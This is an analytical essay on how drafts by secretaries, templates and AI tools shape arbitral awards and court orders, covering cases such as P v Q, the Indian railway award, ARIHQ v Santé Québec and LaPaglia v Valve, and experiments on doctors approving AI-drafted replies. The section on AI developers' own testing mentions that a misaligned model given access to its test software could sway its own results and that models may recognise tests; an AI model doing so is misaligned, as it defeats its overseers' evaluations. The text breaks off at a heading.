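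An award is mostly words, and psychologists disagree about whether anchors change what people believe or only the numbers they give. One theory is that people first consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. A draft that finds the seller liable would then make the arbitrator notice the evidence against the seller. Another theory is that anchors only distort the scale on which people express a judgment. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon found that people gave a lower weight in pounds for a giraffe if they had just estimated a raccoon's weight, but did not think the giraffe was shorter or that fewer grand pianos would balance it. If that theory is right, a figure in a draft could change the damages without changing the arbitrator's view of who is liable.

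Bystranowski and colleagues suggest that each theory may explain part of the effect. The evidence so far is strongest for decisions that end in a number, such as damages, prison sentences or scores.

### What the draft leaves out

People who check a draft usually compare each statement in it with the file. This catches false statements but not omissions, because an omission leaves nothing in the draft to look up. To find one, the checker has to start from the file and check that each important point appears in the draft. That takes much more work, and may require almost as much knowledge of the case as writing the draft.

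Suppose the seller made 20 points in its defence and the secretary summarized 17 of them accurately but left out the other three. An arbitrator who checks all 17 will find no mistakes and may sign with more confidence than before, even though the missing three could include the seller's best point.

The evidence on omissions comes from cases, not experiments. *DJP and others v DJO* (Menon, 2025), a judgment of Singapore's Court of Appeal, describes a clear example from an arbitration about freight railways in India. The contractors wanted extra payment because the government had raised the minimum wage. The company running the project had already defended two similar claims, partly by arguing that the contractors had given notice too late. In the third case it added that the contractors had not kept the required records of their extra costs.

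The same arbitrator presided in all three cases, and the third tribunal used the earlier awards as a template. Its award described the company's argument in essentially the old form and did not mention the missing records. The other two arbitrators had not sat in the earlier cases, so they had no older version of the argument to remember. They also had the company's submissions, but the final award still omitted the point.

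A tribunal's written reasons always leave something out, and they do not have to answer every argument at length. An arbitrator who writes alone can also forget a point, but what gets forgotten is partly random. A template tends to leave out whatever is new about the case, and a drafter who favours one side could just as regularly leave out the other side's best points.

### Less checking

The railway award also contained mistakes that required no special skill to find. The tribunal gave the title of the wrong contract and quoted another contract's version of the price adjustment clause, which had a different formula. It referred to calculations that the company had never submitted in this case. It applied Indian arbitration law to interest and costs, although Singapore law governed the arbitration.

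All three arbitrators were former chief justices of Indian courts. Menon wrote that if the two co-arbitrators did not know about the copying, it was a serious question how they had missed some of these errors. They should have found them by comparing the draft with the contract, the submissions and the evidence.

One likely explanation is that the text looked like a competent award because most of it came from awards in similar disputes. The presiding arbitrator was also a former chief justice of India, whom the co-arbitrators had nominated. Good writing and a good reputation are usually signs that a text is reliable, so busy readers have reason to use them, but neither helps a reader spot a passage that is correct in general and wrong for this case.

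In a letter that Popplewell quotes, the co-arbitrators in *P v Q* said they would most likely have spent exactly as long on drafts their chairman had written alone. They offered this defence to show that the secretary's work had not affected theirs. But it also means that they checked a draft a junior lawyer had worked on no more closely than they would have checked one written entirely by an experienced arbitrator.

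In real criminal cases in Maryland, judges receive a form with a recommended sentence, and officials sometimes fill it in wrongly. According to Rachlinski and colleagues, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl found that these mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences. The facts of the cases cannot easily explain this, because a mistake on the form contains no information about the defendant. The judges may have anchored on the wrong figure or simply trusted the form, but either way they did not fully correct the error.

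Checking less can be sensible when a drafter rarely makes mistakes, because repeating all the work would cost the parties more than the occasional error. An arbitrator can also weigh a case properly and then proofread the award badly. The contractors in the railway case argued similarly that the tribunal had copied only as a "short cut" to express a decision it had properly considered, and that the errors had not affected the result. Missed errors show poor checking, but they are weaker evidence that the signer never decided the case.

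### Agreement or rubber-stamping?

The co-arbitrators in *P v Q* gave the best reply to these concerns. They denied rubber-stamping the drafts, saying they had already formed a preliminary view from the papers. For the longest of the three decisions, they said they had also discussed the issues before the chairman's draft arrived.

If this is accurate, most of the risks are smaller. An arbitrator who already has a view can compare it with the draft's conclusion, and one who knows the file is more likely to notice an omission. A preliminary view can also become an anchor, though it would at least be the arbitrator's own. Menon uses the term "confirmation bias" for how hard it is to persuade decision-makers to change a view they have already formed.

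A high rate of agreement does not show whether the signers were independent. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni in which judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in over 80% of cases. The judges may have adopted the officers' recommendations, or both may have reached the same conclusion from the same facts.

How signers treat bad drafts reveals more about their review than how many drafts they sign overall. Suppose 15 of 100 drafts reach the wrong result. A perfect reviewer signs 85 and rejects 15, while a reviewer who never reads anything signs all 100. An outsider who sees only these totals can't tell whether the first reviewer is careful or fussy, or whether the second had excellent drafts. An outsider who also knows which 15 drafts were wrong can see that the first reviewer caught all of them and the second caught none.

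An experiment could test the effect of the draft directly. Researchers would give many arbitrators the same file about a dispute between a buyer and a seller, and choose at random which side the accompanying draft favours. Then:

influence of the draft = share finding for the buyer after a pro-buyer draft − share finding for the buyer after a pro-seller draft

If 16 of 20 arbitrators find for the buyer after reading a pro-buyer draft, and 8 of 20 do so after reading a pro-seller draft, the drafts' influence is 40 percentage points. Some of this might be honest persuasion, but the result would depend heavily on which draft an arbitrator received. The researchers could ask half of the arbitrators to write down a preliminary view before they see the draft. If the co-arbitrators in *P v Q* were right, the influence should be much smaller in that group.

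The new tribunal in *P v Q* reconsidered the three decisions without the secretary, but it reviewed the finished texts instead of starting again. It kept the decision on record sharing because that decision mostly carried out the parties' agreement. It confirmed the refusal to pause the case for the reasons in the original decision. Arbitrators who had seen only the parties' submissions would have provided a much better test.

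### Two cases of copied reasons

Courts rarely see the draft behind a decision. Copied reasons are an exception, because anyone who has the source can compare the two texts.

In *Cojocaru*, a Canadian case, a boy suffered brain damage at birth. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that the trial judge, Joel Groves, found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors negligent after a 30-day trial and awarded $4 million. He took 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so. Another 40 were in his own words, and seven were a mixture.

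The British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in 2013. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that a judge's job is to decide the case, not to produce original prose. Copying matters because it may be evidence that the reasons do not reflect the judge's own thinking. Canadian law presumes that judges are impartial and do their duty. To rebut that, the hospital's side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that Groves had not considered the issues and decided them independently. McLachlin saw signs of independent thought, because Groves wrote some passages himself and made findings against the plaintiffs, whose text he was copying.

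However, the Supreme Court also found serious errors in his findings of negligence and cleared the hospital, the nurse and two of the doctors. That left only the obstetrician liable, for not obtaining the mother's informed consent. Groves had passed the test for independent judgment and still reached the wrong result for four of the five defendants. The copying may have contributed, because a judge who builds the reasons from one side's submissions starts from that side's selection of the evidence. But judges also make mistakes in reasons they write themselves, so the errors do not prove that the copying misled him.

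The tribunal in the railway case copied at least 212 of the 451 paragraphs in its award (47%), compared with 87% in *Cojocaru*. A Singapore judge still set the award aside, and the Court of Appeal agreed in April 2025.

Disagreeing with a source is better evidence of independent thought than adding new words to it. By the contractors' count, the tribunal had written 169 new paragraphs, about four times as many as Groves, so the amount of original writing can't explain the different outcomes. But Groves had departed from his source on some points, whereas the tribunal resolved every issue the three cases had in common the same way as in the earlier awards. It also copied passages that did not fit the new case.

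The legal tests also differed. In Canada, a reasonable person had to conclude that the judge had failed to decide independently, while in Singapore a fair-minded observer only had to reasonably suspect that the tribunal had a closed mind. Menon thought such an observer would suspect both anchoring and confirmation bias. The court did not have to find that either had affected the arbitrators, and it did not accuse them of bad faith.

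The source of the copied text also mattered. In *Cojocaru* it was one side's argument in the same case, which the other side could answer. The railway tribunal took its text from confidential awards in other cases, and nobody had a chance to comment on using them in this one. Two of the three contractors had not been parties to those cases, and the two co-arbitrators had not sat in them. Menon held that the co-arbitrators' lack of access was unfair in itself, because all the arbitrators should have equal access to the material that influences their decision. The company presumably recognized the text because it had been a party to both earlier cases, and an opponent without that history might never have noticed the copying.

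Finally, an appeal court can correct a judge's mistakes, as the Supreme Court of Canada did. Menon describes two Singapore criminal cases where this happened. In one, a district judge copied a party's submissions, including a typing error. The appeal court gave the judge's decision no weight, examined the evidence itself and reached the same result. In the other, a district judge used identical reasoning to sentence two offenders whose cases differed, and the appeal court reduced a sentence. A court that reviews an award usually can't correct the tribunal's mistakes, which makes a fair process more important in arbitration.

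Appeal courts sometimes order a rehearing instead of deciding the case themselves. The Alberta Court of Appeal did this in *Chang*, a case about copied reasons, according to ABlawg, a blog by the University of Calgary's law faculty.

### What disclosure changes

Menon illustrated why the copying was unfair by asking how everyone would have reacted if the presiding arbitrator had said at the start that he would draw on his earlier awards. The parties would presumably have objected or asked to comment on those awards.

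The parties did have that opportunity in another Singapore case, *CNQ v CNR*, in which one arbitrator decided two related disputes between the same parties in the same way. They could discuss the first award during the second arbitration, and the arbitrator explained how the disputes were similar and how they differed. The court upheld the second award.

The arbitrator in *CNQ v CNR* may have been as anchored to the earlier decision as the arbitrator in the railway case was. Disclosing an anchor does not remove its effect. The judges in the settlement experiment knew where the figure came from and that they had to ignore it, but it still affected their awards. Disclosure also does not substitute for writing the reasons oneself. If Groves had credited the plaintiffs for every copied paragraph, readers would have known who wrote them, but not whether he had properly considered the defence.

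Disclosure helps because it gives other people a chance to correct the signer. If the railway company had seen the draft award, it could have pointed out the missing argument and the wrong clause in an afternoon. Once the award was final, the company had to go to court. The court could cancel all or part of the award or send isolated issues back to the tribunal, but it could not correct the mistakes itself. The timing matters less for court judgments, because the losing side can still raise a mistake on appeal.

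A signer can hide the source of a draft from fellow signers as well as from the parties. Menon did not know whether the co-arbitrators in the railway case were aware of the copying, and held that this made no difference to the outcome. But knowing that the draft came from other disputes could have greatly changed how they read it, because they would have had an obvious reason to check the contract clauses, the governing law and the new arguments.

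## Awards and court orders drafted with AI

In April 2026 a Quebec judge annulled an award because none of the legal authorities the arbitrator relied on existed. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this is the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning. An American had tried the same argument a year earlier with much weaker evidence. Also in 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI.

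### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

The Osman centre in Montreal provides housing and care for adults under contracts with the public health authority. It signed two contracts in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022, and the centre wanted about C$1.2 million for the time in between. The authority refused for the last time in November 2021. A national agreement required a written complaint within 90 days, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such centres, did not send one until August 2024.

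The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as sole arbitrator from a list of ten names. On 7 July 2025 he held a half-day hearing on whether the complaint was too late, and on 8 August he dismissed it. ARIHQ and the centre had argued that the 90-day limit was void, because Quebec's Civil Code does not let a contract change the legal time limit for bringing a claim. Jeanniot answered that this was a forfeiture clause, which the parties were free to agree on. He cited five authorities:

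- **An article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand**, which he quoted. It could not be found.
- **Three judgments of Quebec courts.** Each reference number led to an unrelated case.
- **An arbitral award involving the Sainte-Justine hospital**, which had supposedly accepted a 30-day deadline in a contract. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that there was no such award. A real decision with a similar number was about a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code.

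ARIHQ and the centre asked the Superior Court to annul the award. The health authority replied that the use of AI is not among the legal grounds for annulment. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, Sheehan (2026) accepted this but held that a serious breach of the procedure the parties had agreed on is a ground. The parties had chosen an arbitrator and could expect that person to decide the case and write the reasons. The authority also argued that the court needed an expert to establish that AI was involved. The judge disagreed, because a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities and the references had already turned out to be false.

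In paragraph 87 the judge explained that decision-makers can use human researchers and law clerks, get help with translation and citations, and consult colleagues. But they must remain responsible for the writing, so that nobody could think a third party had taken control of the reasons or been given the job of drafting them. This is stricter than the Dutch and Belgian rulings, which tolerated substantive drafting by an assistant or secretary.

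The judge then concluded from the citations that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result (paragraphs 113 to 115). The five false authorities were the only ones cited in Jeanniot's own analysis. The award's other citations appeared where he summarized the parties' arguments.

Paragraphs 117 to 121 limit the ruling. An award can stand despite a wrong citation or some drafting by AI, for example if the AI played a minimal part or the issue was minor. A court must weigh how serious the breach was and how it affected the process and the award. The judge left open what should happen in an appeal or a judicial review, where a court might keep a decision because it was correct or reasonable. In this case, he thought the breach probably had an important effect, because a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had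 checked the cases.

The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Nobody seems to have appealed, and a later commentary, Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, mentions no appeal.

### Delegation or unchecked citations?

Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, which Mayer Brown quotes, that he had drafted the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted he had not checked them, because he trusted the service.

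The false citations prove that nobody looked them up. They are much weaker evidence of who wrote the reasoning, because the same five references could have appeared whether the AI wrote the whole award or only added authorities to a finished text. The judge in *P v Q* had letters from the arbitrators about how they had worked, but the Quebec judgment lists no lawyer for Jeanniot and mentions no evidence from him.

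The award fits his account only partly. It describes what the invented judgments decided and quotes a sentence from the invented article, so the tool must have supplied more than footnotes. Either the tool wrote those passages, or Jeanniot wrote them from its descriptions of cases he had never read. His account also implies that his first draft stated the law on the decisive point without citing anything, which is possible, since an experienced lawyer can be sure of a rule before looking for a case to support it.

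If Jeanniot told the truth, he probably passed Popplewell's test of making up his own mind. But he lost a chance to find out that he was wrong, because his tool supplied cases whether or not they existed. A lawyer who finds no case supporting a rule has to wonder whether the rule exists, so searching for authority can expose a mistake, much as writing out reasons can.

Checking might not have changed the result. The judge cited a real 2012 decision, *Construction Infrabec*, in which the Quebec Court of Appeal enforced a contract requiring builders to give notice of a claim within 120 days. That court held that the requirement did not conflict with the Civil Code's rule on time limits. Jeanniot could have cited this case and still dismissed the complaint, but he would have had to change his reasoning about forfeiture, because the judge thought that only a statute can create a forfeiture period.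 Another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question. Mayer Brown notes that in England, a challenge could fail if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* puts more weight on Jeanniot's failure to verify authorities that were central to the award and might have affected the outcome. That failure justifies the ruling better than delegation, which the evidence did not establish.

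Appleton argues in *The Arbitrator's Mandate Is Older Than AI* that the Quebec judge only applied an old rule to a new kind of delegate, and traces the rule through *Sacheri* and *P v Q*. The ban on delegating the decision is old, but Appleton reads *P v Q* as banning secretaries from expressing a view on the merits, when Popplewell only advised against it. The Quebec judge was also much more willing to infer delegation. He relied on errors in the text, whereas English and Dutch judges had wanted evidence of what the arbitrators did.

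### LaPaglia v Valve

John LaPaglia buys computer games on Steam, the online store of the American company Valve. He claimed in arbitration that Valve's violations of competition law had made him overpay by about $3,267. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers. The hearing took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The last brief arrived on 23 December 2024, and on 7 January 2025 Saydah rejected all the claims in a 29-page award.

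LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, partly because Saydah had allegedly outsourced the decision to AI. Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, set out the evidence as LaPaglia's lawyer:

- Saydah had told the parties during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.
- He wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galapagos, and issued the award on the day he was due to leave.
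- The award contained claims that nobody had made in the case. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with horror content, and another that Sony and Microsoft had formed a cloud gaming partnership "just last year".
- A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the paragraph about Roblox. ChatGPT answered that the awkward, repetitive and incoherent writing suggested AI.

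Saydah's article and holiday show that he was willing to use AI and was in a hurry, which must be true of many people who write their own decisions. The claims from outside the record are more serious because the parties had no chance to answer them, but they don't show where Saydah got them. The petition described Roblox as a children's game without horror, although its users have published many horror games on it. Sony and Microsoft announced their partnership in 2019, so "just last year" was badly out of date. The phrase may come from an older text, which either an AI or Saydah himself could have copied.

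ChatGPT's opinion that AI wrote the paragraph is almost no evidence that it did. ChatGPT could not look up whether it had written the paragraph for another user, so it had to judge by style. People in a hurry also write awkwardly and repeat themselves. The petition gave no figure for how often ChatGPT wrongly attributes human writing to AI. A fairer test would have mixed the paragraph with others that Saydah wrote before ChatGPT existed, to see how many of the older ones ChatGPT also attributed to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* treats the reliance on ChatGPT as one reason to doubt the whole allegation.

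Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting citations fabricated by AI. It also said the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy traced the quotation to what appears to be an annotation in an old law report, which a legal AI company reproduces on its website.

According to the petition, LaPaglia had also complained that Valve sold him a defective game and refused a refund. He testified about this and Valve cross-examined him, but the award did not address it. This omission is a better sign of careless review, although LaPaglia's lawyer blamed it on the decision to combine the claims. An arbitrator who decides 23 people's claims in two weeks could also forget one without using AI.

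LaPaglia relied on cases in which arbitrators had left decisions to other people. He also cited *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a federal appeals court cancelled an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the tribunal and nobody could determine whether he had influenced the others. That reasoning appeals to challengers because the secrecy of deliberations counts in their favour, whereas in the Yukos case it counted against Russia. But the impostor was an arbitrator who could vote and speak in the deliberations, while an AI tool has no vote. LaPaglia also first had to show that Saydah had used AI.

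The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California did not decide that question. Its ruling of 9 December in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) was based on jurisdiction. A federal court can hear a request to cancel an award if the request itself raises an issue of federal law, or if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Saydah had awarded nothing, and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800 in damages after tripling. LaPaglia argued that lawyers' fees from a new arbitration would bring the total above the limit, but the judge held that those fees did not count. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

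### Two federal judges

On 20 July 2025 a federal court in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The state's lawyers asked for clarification, and the court replaced the order three days later.

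After questions from the Senate, the judge explained in a letter that October that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file (Wingate, 2025). He wrote that the court had then published an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks, and called this "a lapse in human oversight".

In August Wingate had described the errors as "clerical". He now said he meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. That explanation is hard to accept for the four declarations, because declarations are evidence. He also did not say whether he had read the order before the court published it. Whether he read it matters more than which tool the clerk used. He removed the faulty order from public view to keep people from citing it, though a copy remained in the file as an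 exhibit.

The other case was a class action in New Jersey by investors against the drug company CorMedix. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion refusing to dismiss it. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors that the defendants' lawyers had reported to the court by letter. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted court decisions that did not contain the quoted words, and misstated the outcomes of some cases.

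Neals withdrew the opinion. He later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", against the policies of his chambers and the law school. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, he issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the case. This is some evidence that the false quotations had not determined the outcome, but Neals had already committed himself to that outcome in public, which weakens the evidence.

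Litigants know that judges have clerks and interns, but in the CorMedix case they did not know that a chatbot had done some of the intern's research. By his own account, the judge did not know either. In *P v Q*, by contrast, the co-arbitrators knew that their chairman had a secretary. A judge who thinks a careful student has read the cases will probably check a draft for weak arguments and poor writing, but not for fake quotations.

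Both judges introduced new checks. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, and his staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. Neals banned his staff from using AI in research and drafting. Other judges and law professors criticised the ban in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A ban is unlikely to be enough, because his chambers already had a policy against what the intern did.

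Courts have since punished lawyers in a similar position. Mayer Brown reports that in *Hill v. Workday* (April 2026), a federal court in California sanctioned a supervising partner who had never read a brief that an associate prepared with an AI research tool.

### An AI tool compared with a secretary

An AI tool can do much of what a tribunal secretary does, but it differs in ways that affect how well anyone can supervise it.

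| | Tribunal secretary | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Usually a junior lawyer, whose strengths the arbitrator gets to know | Wide knowledge and fast reading, with errors that are harder to predict |
| Accountability | Can lose work or a reputation | Has nothing to lose |
| Availability for questioning | Can explain a draft from memory | Can answer at any time, but may not explain the draft accurately |
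| Records left behind | Emails, drafts and time sheets | Prompts and dated answers, if the user keeps them |
| Decisions touched | A few at a time | Potentially thousands |

A modern AI tool may draw on more law than many secretaries know, and one that searches a reliable database should rarely cite a case that doesn't exist. Jeffrey Hamera, a lawyer quoted in Simson's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (2026), thought Jeanniot's use of AI was already "a little behind the curve". But the type of error matters as well as the number. A secretary who can't find a supporting case will normally say so, and the arbitrator then knows that the search failed. Jeanniot's tool produced complete references with plausible names and numbers, which gave no sign of a failed search.

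The arbitrator signs the award, so only the arbitrator answers to the parties for it, whether a secretary or an AI tool helped draft it. A secretary still has a personal reason to be careful, which gives the arbitrator some reason to trust the secretary. A company that sells an AI tool also wants a good reputation, but it will probably never hear about most mistakes in individual awards.

Questioning an AI tool about its draft is of limited use, because it may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it wrote the text. But if someone has saved the instructions and the same version of the tool is still available, a researcher can give it the file twenty times, or change which side the user seems to favour, and see whether the conclusion changes. Nobody could do that with Valasek, the assistant in the Yukos arbitration. These tests would show how the tool behaves, but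 not how far its draft influenced the arbitrator.

Drafting with AI could also leave better records than drafting by a secretary. A dated chat history might show whether an arbitrator reached a conclusion before the draft existed, which Russia could not find out in the Yukos case. Jeanniot's could show whether he gave the tool finished reasoning and asked for citations, as he said, or asked it to write the award. But a chat history might reveal as much about the deliberations as an email to a secretary, so tribunals would have the same reasons to keep it confidential. Sheehan warned that entering confidential information into an AI tool could itself breach the secrecy of deliberations.

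The greatest difference is scale. If thousands of arbitrators use an AI model that tends to favour sellers, the problem is the same as with permanent WTO staff, but much larger. The tendency won't appear in every case, because different instructions will produce different drafts, but each arbitrator sees too few drafts to notice it.

### Cases that come to light through errors

Jeanniot's award and the two federal orders came under suspicion because outsiders found mistakes they could check without access to anyone's deliberations. The lawyers in the CorMedix case could find the errors without suspecting AI, and they did not mention it in their letter to the judge. They knew what their clients had said and could look up the cited cases. LaPaglia had no invented case to point to, so he could offer only odd sentences and ChatGPT output about the text as evidence.

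If Jeanniot's tool had cited *Construction Infrabec* in the award and summarized it accurately, ARIHQ would have found a real and relevant case when it looked up the reference, even though he had checked just as little. The award would very likely have survived, because a Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Whether a signer gets caught can therefore depend more on how good the tool is than on how carefully the signer reviewed the draft.

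An arbitrator could also let an AI tool decide the whole case, then sign after checking that every citation is real. That check is worth doing because it protects the parties from invented law, but it also removes the kind of evidence that exposed Jeanniot. Neither the check nor the printed cases that Wingate's staff now attach can reveal an omission. Simson asked how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without glaring errors like Jeanniot's, and the text alone will rarely be enough to do so.

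Counting the known cases doesn't help much either. According to Appleton, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases involving AI hallucinations had 1,455 entries by 17 May 2026. It can't include AI drafts with no visible mistakes.

The number of known cases of invented citations can fall even if just as many people sign AI drafts without reading them. Suppose 1,000 signers each approve one unread AI draft, and 10% of the drafts contain an invented citation. If the losing side finds every one, 100 cases come to light. If a better tool reduces the share to 1%, only 10 cases come to light, a fall of 90%.

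## What to expect when people sign off on AI-drafted evaluations

Losing parties could rarely show that a secretary's draft had changed an award, because nobody could run the case again with a different draft. Researchers can do this with AI drafts by giving many people the same file and a draft with known faults, then counting how many approve it.

Such drafts are already common. Doctors use AI to draft replies to patients, which often include a judgment about whether a symptom is serious. Since June 2025, staff at the US Food and Drug Administration have had an AI tool called Elsa, which can summarize reports of side effects and help them review plans for clinical trials. Peer reviewers, the scientists who advise a journal or conference on whether to accept a paper, use chatbots too. In November 2025 Pangram, which makes software to detect AI-written text, estimated that AI had entirely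 written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The figure is rough because detectors can misjudge individual reviews.

### How AI developers use their own models

Before an AI company releases a model, it usually tests whether the model is dangerous and publishes the results in a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. To find out whether the model lies, cheats or evades control, the company relied partly on automated tests and automated analysis of the model's behaviour during a trial inside the company. People ran some of the other tests, including some on biological and chemical weapons.

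For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wanted to know how often the model recognised a test and let that affect what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a 6 or higher. Someone who approves a report containing that percentage relies on many small judgments by a model, and is unlikely to have read most of the transcripts.

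Models also help to build the tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the company had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing it, and admitted that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results.

In August 2026 Anthropic had a model check a finished draft of its *Risk Report* (2026), which contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to find anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. Mythos 5 took 24 minutes and began its review by disclosing a conflict of interest,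 because it was one of the models the report assessed.

A model did not write the whole assessment for a person to sign in any of these cases, so a doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply is more like the arbitrator with a secretary than the people in these cases are. But models did supply many of the judgments that the final assessments relied on.

### Five predictions

The legal cases and the research on clerks suggest five things about people who sign AI-drafted evaluations. One concerns drafts that get every fact right but give some facts too much or too little weight.

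| Prediction | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time spent and edits made will not show who judged | The co-arbitrators' hours in *P v Q* and the assistant's 2,625 hours in the Yukos case |
| Influence will be largest in close, important cases | The effect of clerks' politics on Supreme Court votes |
| Signers will catch checkable errors more often than wrong weightings | The invented authorities in the Quebec award, which the losing side could look up |
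| Omissions will pass | The missing argument in the Indian railway award, which three former chief justices signed |
| One drafter used everywhere will repeat the same mistake across many reports | The railway tribunal's template and the WTO's permanent staff |

These are guesses based on a small and unusual set of cases, most of which became public because a losing party had a grievance and the money to pursue it. The experiments support some of these guesses much better than others.

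### Hours and edits

The most direct test of human review is a simulation reported in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which Biro and colleagues published in April 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

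According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and between 35% and 45% of the flawed replies went out unedited.

Those figures imply that between four and eight doctors edited a flawed draft and still left the error in, since 13 to 15 missed an error and only seven to nine sent the draft untouched. Their edits would look like careful review to anyone who did not know where the error was. An unedited draft is just as ambiguous, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and a careful doctor might have sent them as they were.

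Records from real clinics have the same limitation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts. The share rose from 12% to 20% after the AI was given better instructions. The rise could be due to better drafts or to readers becoming less critical, and the logs don't show which.

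These doctors and nurses ignored four drafts in five, which counts against the idea that busy professionals will approve whatever a machine gives them. Some may have disagreed with the content, while others may have disliked the tone or found it quicker to type two lines themselves.

The time someone spends on a draft is no easier to interpret. The Dartmouth paper *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, and concluded that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a draft may therefore be unusually careful or may have received a bad draft. P's lawyers had the same trouble interpreting the co-arbitrators' hours.

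So the first prediction holds up well. Edits become informative only when someone already knows which drafts are wrong, as Biro and colleagues did.

### Close cases and routine ones

Peer review is a good place to test the second prediction, because conferences score papers and accept those above a rough threshold. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues studied the reviews for ICLR in 2024 and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of them. When they compared similar papers near the threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those without one.

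Arithmetic partly explains that pattern, because a slightly more generous score can change the decision only on a borderline paper. The comparison was also not a randomized experiment, and reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway. But the result resembles the one for law clerks, whose politics mattered mainly when the justices were divided.

Two randomized experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues provide better evidence that AI text can change what people think about disputed questions. The 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, some with a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. The attitudes those people later reported had moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias did not prevent it. This effect goes further than anchoring a number. However, the participants were members of the public writing a short text,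 and they had no file of evidence to check it against.

Biro's results fit the prediction much less well. The doctors were answering ordinary messages, yet they left most of the errors in, even though a doctor should want to correct them. If a drafter's influence were confined to close cases, the doctors should have caught these errors easily.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. They gave 44 doctors six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received correct advice throughout, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

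The clerk studies measured only the effect of clerks' political leanings, so they could not have detected the effect of plain mistakes in a draft. Such mistakes can occur in any case, however clear the right answer is. They may even be more likely to survive in routine cases, where the signer expects no trouble.

The second prediction should therefore be split in two. A drafter's leanings will probably change the most decisions in close cases, while a drafter's mistakes may cause the most harm in routine ones. It is still unclear whether a case's importance changes how much influence the drafter has. Supreme Court clerks had more effect in prominent cases, but no real patient depended on the answers in these medical experiments, and the doctors might have read more carefully if one had.

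### Checkable errors and wrong weightings

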